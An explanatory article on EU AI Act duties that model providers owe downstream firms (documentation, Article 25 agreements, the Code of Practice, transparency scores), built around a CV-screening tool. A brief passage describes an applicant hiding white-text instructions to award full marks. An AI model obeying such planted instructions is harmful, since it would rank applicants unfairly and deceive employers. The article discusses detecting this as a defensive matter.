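# Duties on AI model providers to make safe downstream use practical

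## Who builds on whom, and what each can control

A provider duty is a legal or voluntary obligation on a company that develops an AI model to supply what others need to use it safely. The company may have to hand over documentation, answer technical questions, offer filtering software, mark AI-generated content or run a channel for reporting abuse. These duties matter because most companies that sell AI products rent or download a model rather than train their own, then adapt it and sell the result under their own name. They are then responsible for a product whose main component they did not make and often cannot inspect.

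The arrangement spread quickly. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 35 and 67 per cent of businesses had adopted AI within a few years of the first popular general-purpose models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year.

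### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a firm of 20 people sells employers software that screens job applications. Five of them write code, none has trained a language model, and the firm has no in-house lawyer. The software sends each CV and the job advertisement to a large language model on another company's computers, and the model returns a score and two sentences of reasons. The firm reaches the model through an API (application programming interface, a connection between two companies' software) and pays by the amount of text. At one customer, a logistics company, a recruiter sees 200 applicants for a warehouse job in ranked order and reads the top 30.

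The company that trained the model is the model provider. The screening firm is the downstream provider because it builds the model into a product that it offers to others. The logistics company is the deployer because it uses the product in its own work, and its recruiter is the end user. The applicants are outside this chain and did not choose the tool, but they lose out on a job if it ranks them wrongly. Real chains often have more links, and Williams and colleagues also count cloud companies, data suppliers, sites that host models for download, and app stores.

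Each party can steer the model within limits that the party above it sets. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies place ahead of a user's text, the model developer's instructions take precedence, followed by those of the company that built the application, then the user's. So the screening firm can tell the model to ignore names and photographs, but it cannot override the model provider's instructions.

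### Who knows what

The model provider knows what text the model was trained on, including whether it contained many CVs from some countries and few from others. It also has the results of its own tests, including those the model failed. It can change the model's behaviour through further training, or withdraw a version altogether. It may also see abuse that no single customer could recognise. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page. One employer would take this for an oddity, if it noticed at all, but a provider that finds the same line in applications to forty employers knows that somebody is circulating it.

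The provider learns other facts only if somebody sends them. The screening firm decided what the score should measure and which kinds of job the tool should cover. The employer knows that the warehouse job requires a forklift licence, that older applicants have complained before, and who in the personnel department can overrule a ranking. Williams and colleagues write that companies that modify a model know only partly how its developer made it, and that the developer, in turn, is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification.

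Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes to allot duties according to who controls the relevant feature, who can foresee the harm, who profits, and who has the means to act. By these criteria, the model's maker should deal with a model that leaks personal data from its training set, and the employer should check its own hiring for discrimination. Teichmann expects this division to leave nobody with tasks beyond their reach. That seems optimistic for the CV tool, because the employer can foresee discrimination but may have no means of finding out why the tool discriminates.

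Hopkins and colleagues give this dependence a mathematical form. Write *g*(*x*) for the rented model's output on a CV *x*, and *h* for the firm's own software, which takes in both the CV and that output. The finished tool computes

*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, *g*(*x*)).

The firm can change only *h*. If the provider replaces *g* with *g′*, then to keep treating applicants the same way, the firm needs an *h′* for which *h′*(*x*, *g′*(*x*)) equals the old *h*(*x*, *g*(*x*)). Control is "dispersed", in the paper's term, when no such *h′* is available to the firm. Because *h* also receives the raw CV, a firm with unlimited money could ignore *g′* and rebuild the old model from scratch, but that option isn't available to a firm of twenty people.

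The same researchers took a hiring tool as their case for studying explanations. An employer has to explain a rejection, but each company in the chain can explain only its own step, so the last one must stitch the pieces together. They proved that, for a chain of *d* steps, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

*C*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × (error at the top of the chain) + *K*(1 + *C* + … + *C*<sup>*d*−2</sup>),

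where the constants *C* and *K* depend on how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and how noisy each explanation is. When *C* is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, applicants who followed the stitched explanation had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision than applicants who got an explanation of the whole system. The CV tool has only two steps, so compounding would be mild, and the simulations used small networks and artificial data, which makes them a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model. The cause is real enough, though. The last company in the chain cannot look inside a component that somebody else runs.

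A firm that downloads an open-weight model can inspect it, retrain it and keep one version for as long as it likes. The provider can no longer see how people use the model or cut off anyone who abuses it. Retraining can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour, whether the model is rented or downloaded. Williams and colleagues cite research in which this happened after further training on harmless, widely used data.

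### Four kinds of duty

Provider duties differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. A duty to inform leaves the most, because the provider only documents what the model can do, where it fails and what the acceptable use policy forbids, and the screening firm has to read this, understand it and act on it. Under a duty to assist on request, the provider must answer questions the documents do not cover, such as whether anyone has tested the model on CVs in Polish, but this helps only a firm that knows what to ask.

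Under a duty to equip, the provider supplies working tools, such as a safety classifier, a set of bias tests, or a searchable log of the model's answers. The firm still has to install them and choose the settings. Under a duty to build protection in, the provider puts the safeguard into the model or the service, and the firm gets it without doing anything. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concerns AI systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It lists possible safeguards of both kinds, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse.

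One can measure whether any of this makes safe use easy in practice by looking at what the safeguard costs per use, how many working days it takes to get running, whether an ordinary software developer can set it up or the firm must hire a specialist, and whether it is on by default. Explaining a ranking shows why the cost matters. Hopkins and colleagues note that the standard method can take hundreds or even thousands of queries to a model for one explanation. If the screening firm pays one cent each time the model reads a CV, explaining one score with 500 queries costs €5, and explaining the scores of all 200 warehouse applications costs €1,000, so the firm won't do it even though it could.

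The last measure, protection by default, is attractive because it reaches customers who never open the documentation. But it also applies the provider's guess about what is safe to people whose work the provider does not know. For example, a filter that blocks talk of disability might stop the CV tool from detecting an applicant's request for an accessible interview room. Williams and colleagues warn that a legal duty to prevent risky modifications could make developers too restrictive. In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues found that a downstream company could undo a fairness constraint that the model's developer had trained in, but only by compromising other things it wanted from the model.

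### The AI Act's roles and dates

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats models and the systems that companies build from them separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The model's maker is therefore the provider of a model, and the screening firm is the provider of a system. A deployer, such as the logistics company, is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exception covers a private person who makes a malicious fake picture at home, so other law, chiefly criminal law, has to deal with them.

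The Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model that generates text, speech, images or video if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers information about them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning potential harm on the scale of the whole EU market or of society. Its provider must also test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to inform downstream providers unless the model is in this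 upper tier.

A firm that retrains someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model at the 10²⁵-operation threshold, that means more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is over thirty times the computation needed to reach the lower tier, and far more than the screening firm will ever use.

AI systems are "high-risk" mostly because of how they are used. The category covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring. The CV tool is almost certainly high-risk, judging by the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, although the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding. In those examples, software that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk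 even if recruiters can override it, while software that only sorts CVs into a searchable database is not. The screening firm will therefore have to manage risks, write technical documentation and show that its product conforms. Article 25 governs what it can ask of its suppliers. The employer will have to provide human oversight and keep the tool's logs for at least six months.

| Date | What starts to apply |
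|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines; marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Provider duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
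| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them a few days beforehand, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The Commission had wanted to tie the new date to the arrival of those standards, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They may regret that choice, because the standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month. The delay does not affect the duties on model providers. Enforcement of those duties has begun on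 schedule, at least formally, and Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The order of the dates mostly helps the screening firm, since its supplier must provide information well before the firm has to use it. But if the firm rents an older model, such as one released in spring 2025, the documentation may not arrive until August 2027, four months before the firm's own deadline. The firm can avoid that deadline if its system is already on the market by December 2027, because the system then stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A firm that rents its model only partly controls whether that happens, because the provider can retire the model version the system uses.

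### Duties on providers or penalties on users

The CV tool might rank women lower for warehouse jobs without anyone intending or noticing it. In that case the recruiter hasn't misused the tool, so a penalty for misuse by users would apply to no one. Only the firm and the model provider could have found the fault. If the recruiter instead tells the tool to drop everyone over fifty, the culprit can be identified and could lose their job, and the employer's logs contain the instruction. A filter from the model provider might catch that plain wording but miss a request to drop everyone who left school before 1995.

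The applicant with the hidden white text is a harder case. The application identifies whom to punish, but an employer can punish only what it detects, and the model provider is best placed to detect the text. A penalty on the user may therefore depend on a duty on the provider. Lawmakers deciding where to put money and political effort need to know when a duty on the provider prevents more harm than a penalty on the user, after accounting for the burden the duty places on the many customers who were doing nothing wrong.

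## Documentation that providers must hand over

Documentation is the least that a model provider can supply, and the AI Act requires it from almost every company that sells access to a general-purpose model. The CV-screening firm needs it before writing any code, to find out whether the provider allows the model to be used in hiring, what the model can read, where it tends to go wrong, and which of these things the firm must test itself.

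### Article 53 and Annex XII

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires a model provider to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Because the duty extends to companies that only "intend" to do so, the screening firm can ask for the documentation while it is still comparing suppliers. The logistics company that uses the finished tool has no such right, and neither do its recruiter or the applicants. The logistics company therefore has to get its information about the model from the screening firm. By contrast, the safety data sheet for a hazardous chemical is passed to each business down the supply chain that works with it.

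The documentation must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. Those items, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page, are mostly practical. They cover the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed for integration, and the type, origin and curation methods of the training data. The list does not include test results or known failures. A provider that supplies every item but leaves customers unaware of a serious weakness therefore still breaches Article 53.

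The requirement about obligations covers only those under the AI Act. The screening firm must also obey equality and data protection law, and it may need information about the model to defend itself against a discrimination claim. Recital 101, which accompanies the annex on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* page, refers to obligations "under this or other regulations", but a recital guides interpretation and can't create a duty that the article leaves out. The Act will itself require the firm to manage the risk of discrimination, as the provider of a high-risk system, but that duty doesn't begin until December 2027. Until then, a model provider could reply that the firm has nothing to comply with, and the firm would have to rely on its right to understand the model's limitations.

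A provider may also hold back trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property. The article sets no procedure for deciding what counts as a secret, so the provider decides first, and the customer usually can't judge whether it decided fairly. Some protection is reasonable, because a document that thousands of companies can request won't stay confidential for long. But almost any fact about training data is commercially sensitive in some way, so a provider that uses the exception freely could withhold most of the information the duty covers.

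Article 53(2) sets the conditions for the open-source exemption, which covers only models below the systemic-risk tier. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption presumably exists because people who can download a model can examine it themselves, though a firm with five programmers can do so only partly. They can run as many tests as they like, but they can't work out from the weights which languages the training text was in or which safety tests the developer ran and the model failed.

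### The Model Documentation Form

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by 13 independent experts, turns these requirements into a template. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that by December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full, xAI had signed in part, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed.

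The template for this documentation is the *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each row show whether the information is for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Part of the Form | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities may see |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; release dates; any earlier model it derives from | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
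| Model properties | Architecture, in about 20 words; size, as one of eight bands; types and maximum sizes of input and output | Main design choices and the reasons for them; the exact number of parameters |
| Distribution and licence | Ways to get access; type of licence; any code or data the provider also makes available | Links to each channel, with the level of access; the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or forbidden uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system; tools, hardware and software for integration | Nothing further |
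| Training process | Nothing | Stages of training; what the provider optimised the model for; why it made its main choices |
| Data | Types of data; broad sources, such as web crawling or user data; how the provider cleaned and processed them | How the provider obtained and selected the data; the amount; languages, regions and subjects; measures to detect unsuitable sources; measures to detect bias |
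| Computation and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy; computation needed to run the model |

Providers are supposed to give downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. The authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks for it, and only the items they strictly need. The Form gives a recommended length for most written answers. These lengths total about 1,120 words for the answers meant for downstream providers and about 1,900 for those meant only for authorities.

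The data rows matter most to the screening firm. It will learn, for instance, that the provider crawled the web and filtered out advertisements, but not whether the text was mainly English or how much came from eastern Europe. It won't see the 200 words on bias either. An inspector who reads them may still learn little, because the row covers the methods, "if any", that the provider used to address bias in the data, not how much bias remained. The Form's division between what downstream providers and inspectors see follows Annex XII, which mentions only the type, origin and curation of data. On model size, downstream providers get less than the annex lists, because the Form gives them a band, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters, instead of the number.

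The Code's documentation form has no row for test results or known failures, for any recipient. Yet Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical documentation for authorities to include the results of the model's evaluation. For systemic-risk models, another chapter of the Code covers this information in a separate safety report to the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies should publish a summary of that report where this is needed to reduce risk. If the developer of a less powerful model knows that it misreads employment gaps as dishonesty, the form has no place to record this.

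The Commission could fix this fairly easily by adding one line to Annex XII, such as "results of evaluations relevant to foreseeable uses, including failures". Article 53(6) lets it amend the annex as technology changes through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Providers would probably object that a list of weaknesses helps attackers. The worry is fair for methods of getting round a safety filter, but much less so for poor accuracy on Polish CVs.

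### Asking for more

Measure 1.2 of the Code covers part of what the Form leaves out. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to publish a contact point where downstream providers can request documentation. On request, signatories must also supply further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system and to comply with the Act. They have 14 days from the request, except in exceptional circumstances, which the measure doesn't define. The trade-secret exception applies here too.

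The table below sorts some of the screening firm's likely questions by where it could find an answer.

| Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| May we use this model to rank job applicants? | In the Form, under acceptable use policy, intended uses and suitable systems |
| Can it read a twelve-page CV with scanned certificates? | In the Form, under input types and maximum size |
| Is it a retrained version of a model we have already tested? | In the Form, under earlier models |
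| How much of the training text was in Polish? | On request, because the row on languages is for authorities |
| Do the model's scores change with an applicant's name, sex or age? | On request, if the provider has tested this |
| Which recruitment sites did the training CVs come from? | Perhaps nowhere, because the provider may call it a trade secret |
| Does our finished tool rank women lower for warehouse jobs? | Nowhere in the provider's files, because only the firm has the finished tool |

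The question about names, sex and age shows the main weakness of a right to information. Measure 1.2 obliges a provider to share what is necessary, but not to run tests it hasn't already run. "We have not evaluated this" would be a complete answer, and the firm would at least know that the provider had no results to share. If the firm asks a vague question, such as whether the model is biased, it can also expect a vague reply, such as a link to a policy page. It will do better to ask for any results on scoring or ranking people by sex or age, and to explain which of its duties under the Act depends on the answer.

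Two weeks is quick for one question, but an answer often prompts further questions, and three rounds could take six weeks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the 14-day limit also covers the ordinary documentation, which would help a firm still choosing a supplier. The limit doesn't bind a provider that hasn't signed the Code, but Article 53 still does. A firm that gets no answer can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and Article 25(4) may separately entitle it to help under a written agreement.

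The firm can sometimes test the model faster than it can get an answer from the provider. To find out whether a name affects the score, it could run 200 CVs through the model twice, changing only the name. This would cost €4 at one cent per reading and take a programmer perhaps a day. The result would also be more useful than the provider's figures, because the test would use the firm's own instructions and the kind of CV it receives. The documents most worth demanding are therefore those that testing can't replace, such as an account of the training data, a list of failures the firm wouldn't have thought to look for, and notice of changes to the model.

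### What providers publish

OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page links to summaries of training data, usage policies and system cards. A system card is a report that a provider publishes when it releases a model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The model documentation itself isn't on the page, so customers have to request it through OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* web form. Google has a similar arrangement. On its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page, regulators and downstream providers are directed to choose their role before sending an enquiry.

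This is consistent with Measure 1.2, under which companies publish a contact point for requests, but it fits poorly with the Form's statement that downstream providers should get their information proactively. It makes little practical difference to the screening firm if the firm knows that the documents exist, but a firm that doesn't know won't ask for them. Researchers and journalists also can't check the quality of the completed forms if they aren't online. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the forms but doesn't require them to.

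Some of the Form's contents are already public because other rules require it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro models. It gives the provider's name and address and the models' names, and states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model. Google dated it 2 July 2026, a month before the Commission could begin to enforce the duty. For details, it refers readers to the model cards, which are shorter documents that each cover one model.

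The scores that Wan and colleagues gave for public disclosure in 2025 show that system cards and the Form cover almost opposite topics. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table.

| Topic (points available) | In the downstream part of the Form? | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information, such as size and architecture (4) | Partly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
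| Size, languages and subjects of training data (5) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks and risk testing (5) | No | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards in the model, and whether they work (5) | No | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Acceptable use policy and its enforcement (5) | Partly | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A firm that wants to know what Claude or an OpenAI model got wrong in testing should therefore start with the system card. For the model's architecture and approximate size, it needs the Form. Neither document lists the languages in the training data. What companies do publish about data can be too vague to use. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scoring record behind Anthropic's column, notes that Anthropic mentions training on data from users who opted in but doesn't make clear which products this covers. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* says the scorers found no information about the web crawling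 behind Mistral's training data, although Mistral later signed the Code in full.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These scores come from the third edition of the index, published in December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their flagship models. Seven companies filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

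Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. This overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. But transparency did decline in some respects. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computation and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2025, 30 per cent of those approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024.

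On the 36 downstream indicators, which cover use policies, monitoring, safeguards and effects after release, companies scored between 7 and 33, with an average of 17.8. They averaged 75 per cent on safeguards for customers, which include guidance on responsible use and recommended defences against attacks, but only 25 per cent on usage data. So a firm can generally find out which safeguards a provider recommends, but it will struggle to learn how other customers use the model. All 13 companies publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, don't explain how they number and retire versions. The screening firm needs this information if it wants its rankings to stay the same.

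The clearest gap is in test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. The researchers attribute the gap to commercial incentives, because good capability scores attract customers while a published list of risks may lead to lawsuits. If so, voluntary documentation will always include little of the same information that Annex XII omits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the same pattern, with developers of the most advanced models rarely reporting results on tests of responsible AI.

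IBM scored 95, including full marks on all 34 indicators about data, computation and other inputs. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that trade secrets make such disclosure impossible. IBM put the cost of developing its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to withhold information about their data. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand documentation because they take on the model's risks. That is plausible, but Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39. A firm of twenty people also has less power than a bank to demand documentation from a supplier.

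The index has two limits as evidence about the AI Act. It measures what companies tell the public, so a low score doesn't show that a company withholds documents from customers who ask. The researchers also chose the models in May 2025, before the duties applied, and say that the Code had probably not yet affected the scores.

### Whether anyone reads it

Downstream developers complain about documentation. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on other organisations' models, sorted 874 cases from a public database of AI incidents, and surveyed 86 practitioners. The survey respondents rated eleven obstacles to preventing failures from 1 to 5. Poor documentation, meaning missing or incomplete records of how a model or dataset might fail, tied with staff shortages for the highest rating, 4.26.

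The lead is slim, though, since ten of the eleven obstacles scored between 4.00 and 4.26. Respondents were also rating a list of problems that earlier interviewees had raised, and only four of those 16 interviewees brought up documentation themselves. One of the four said published test results often don't match the task a project needs. The screening firm would have the same problem if its supplier had tested the model on exam questions but never on CVs.

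Only five of the 16 interviewees described checking the available information about a model's ethics or robustness before using it, and three described looking into the contents of datasets. Eight relied on the companies behind the models to have dealt with these issues. One said that people choose Meta's models because "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". By contrast, 96 per cent of survey respondents called it very or extremely important to check a model's original training data. The survey didn't measure how many actually do so, because Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and reading about the model wasn't one of them.

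Most of the interviewees came through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download. Many of these models probably fall under the open-source exemption, so stricter enforcement of Article 53 would do little for the people who use them. The incident data are a better argument for the Form as it stands. Irresponsible or unintended use was involved in 30.9 per cent of the incidents, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns. The Form's rows on intended uses and unsuitable systems address this problem, and filling them in takes a provider almost no effort.

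No published study appears to track whether downstream teams read a provider's documentation and change their products because of it. The nearest evidence is about popularity. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the widely downloaded models had one, though some cards were far more informative than others. The study also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation with higher weekly downloads afterwards. This suggests that developers notice documentation when they choose a model, but downloads don't measure whether the resulting products were safer.

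Many model cards would be of limited use even to a careful reader because of what they leave out. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from published guidelines, documentation frameworks, earlier studies and ten real model cards. Developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability, and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. For a hiring tool, fairness and explainability matter most.

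Length and layout also affect how useful documentation is. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short, visual summary of an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report, in a study of 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Developers rated the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. Participants found the card quicker to understand, but some thought it too simple for complex decisions. A provider could give the screening firm's five programmers one page on the model's main uses and failures, and attach the full test results for whoever must approve the product.

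## Contracts, technical access and help with compliance

A model provider's documentation gives the screening firm measurements that somebody else has made. The firm needs the provider's help to test a new version of the model before its customers start using it, or to talk to an engineer when scores drop overnight. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this kind of help but leaves the details to a contract between the two companies, so what the firm gets will depend partly on its bargaining power.

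### Two duties to help

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it, such as a model, tool or service, to have a written agreement. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the agreement must specify the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that will enable the system's provider to comply fully with the Act.

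For the screening firm, technical access might mean a month to test a new model version before the provider withdraws the old one. Suppose the firm keeps 1,000 test CVs, each in ten variants that differ in name, age or layout. Running all 10,000 through both versions would cost €200 at one cent per reading, and the firm would learn whose ranking the change affects. The provider couldn't supply this information in a document, because it has neither the firm's instructions nor its test CVs. "Capabilities" might cover a function the firm can't build alone, such as a log of which model version produced each score.

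Article 25(2) applies when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose the logistics company cancels the CV tool and asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead. The company has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker must cooperate with it. Where relevant, the maker must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

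That list is more specific than anything in Article 25(4), and it includes the failures that Annex XII leaves out. But only the original provider of a *system* owes this help. The screening firm rents a model and builds the system itself, so it has to rely on Article 25(4). It would benefit from copying the list into its contract.

| | Article 53(1)(b) | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
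| Who must help | Provider of a general-purpose model | Original provider of a system that another company makes high-risk | Supplier of a model, tool or other part of a high-risk system |
| Who receives help | Any company that builds the model into a system, or intends to | The company that made the system high-risk | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Form of help | Documentation | Documentation, known failures, access for testing | Whatever the written agreement specifies, if it is enough for compliance |
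| Can the supplier opt out in its terms? | No | Yes | The text has no opt-out |
| Starts to apply, for hiring tools | August 2025 for new models | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

Both paragraphs of Article 25 belong to the high-risk rules, so lawmakers postponed them with the rest. Until December 2027, the firm can ask for an agreement, but the AI Act gives it no right to one.

The same lawmakers also made the duties stricter. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names AI models in Article 25(4) and lets authorities fine companies that breach either paragraph. Article 25(4) places the duty on both parties, so if it is read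 literally, the screening firm could be fined because its supplier refused to sign. A sensible regulator would pursue the supplier, but the firm should keep a record of its requests.

The protection for trade secrets is unclear. Article 25(5) protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but not paragraph 4. Paragraph 3 only sets out when a product manufacturer counts as a provider and requires no disclosure, so the reference to it looks like a numbering error. Recital 88 extends the protection to suppliers' information, and a model provider would rely on that recital.

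### When the model comes through a cloud service

To make a written agreement with its suppliers, the firm must know who they are. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't know. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities, published the paper in June, shortly before the amendments became law. The paper discloses support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and states that they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft sells cloud access to other companies' models, so it has a direct interest in the outcome, though some of Schnurr's proposals would give it more work.

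Schnurr compares two routes for getting information to the provider of a high-risk system. On the direct route, every supplier deals with the provider. On the step-by-step route, each company deals only with its immediate supplier, which gets what it needs from the next one up. The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct route, because it mentions only the system's provider and the third party. Schnurr nevertheless recommends the step-by-step route, because a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and that supplier may not know that its product has ended up in a high-risk system.

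Suppose the screening firm picks its model from a cloud company's catalogue. Its contract is with the cloud company, but a third company trained the model. The firm wants to know whether the model scores Polish CVs lower than German ones. Under the direct route, the firm would need a separate agreement with the model provider, which may not know the firm exists. Under the step-by-step route, the firm asks the cloud company, which passes the question to the model provider.

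This is less work for the firm, but any link in the supply chain can fail. As Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) largely doesn't cover what suppliers owe one another further up the chain. If the cloud company's own contract doesn't oblige the model provider to answer such questions, the firm's request may stop there. The cloud company might then be in breach of its agreement with the firm, but the firm still wouldn't have its answer. The Commission could close this gap by stating in guidance that a supplier must secure from its own suppliers whatever it owes its customers.

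The firm can go to the model provider for documentation without going through the cloud company, because its right to documentation under Article 53 doesn't depend on a contract with the provider. If the provider has signed the Code of Practice, the firm can send its question to the provider's contact point. For technical access, the firm still depends on the cloud company, which may also hold the only usable logs. Schnurr notes that a firm using a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs.

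AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software along the way, make the problem harder. Schnurr gives the example of an agent that analyses job applications using several models and data sources. If it looks up an applicant's former employer through a search engine, the connection exists only while the agent is running. The search company doesn't know the agent exists, so it can hardly have signed an agreement about it. Schnurr would therefore apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.

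That limit seems reasonable for a search engine, which would otherwise owe help to every hiring tool that sent it a query, but much less reasonable for the model that produces the score. Under Schnurr's rule, the model's provider, which has the most influence over the ranking, would owe the screening firm nothing under Article 25(4) if the firm got the model through a cloud company. The rule is safe only if the cloud company has a firm duty to pass requests on, and the Act doesn't clearly impose one.

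Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so it covers even a developer that gives its model away. This is stricter than Article 53, which exempts most such developers from documentation duties. Yet if a firm downloads the model from a website, its only link to the developer may be a standard licence. If that licence doesn't count as a contract concerning the hiring tool, Schnurr's rule would undo most of what lawmakers achieved by covering these models.

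### What the firm can ask for

Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as requiring a supplier to provide only what the firm needs for a specific obligation under the Act, and only as far as the state of the art allows. The supplier may decline anything beyond that. A popular model provider has thousands of customers, and vague questions from some of them would delay its answers to the others.

Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more its supplier should have to share. By this test, the screening firm could ask a lot of its model provider, because the model reads the CV, sets the score and writes the reasons. It could ask less of the company whose software turns scanned pages into text, although that software might also lower some applicants' scores by garbling foreign names.

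Schnurr argues that the supplier must at least provide relevant information that the firm can't reasonably obtain itself. Under this standard, a provider could fairly tell the firm to test for itself whether names affect scores, but it would have to disclose which groups its own bias tests left out, because the firm can't find that out.

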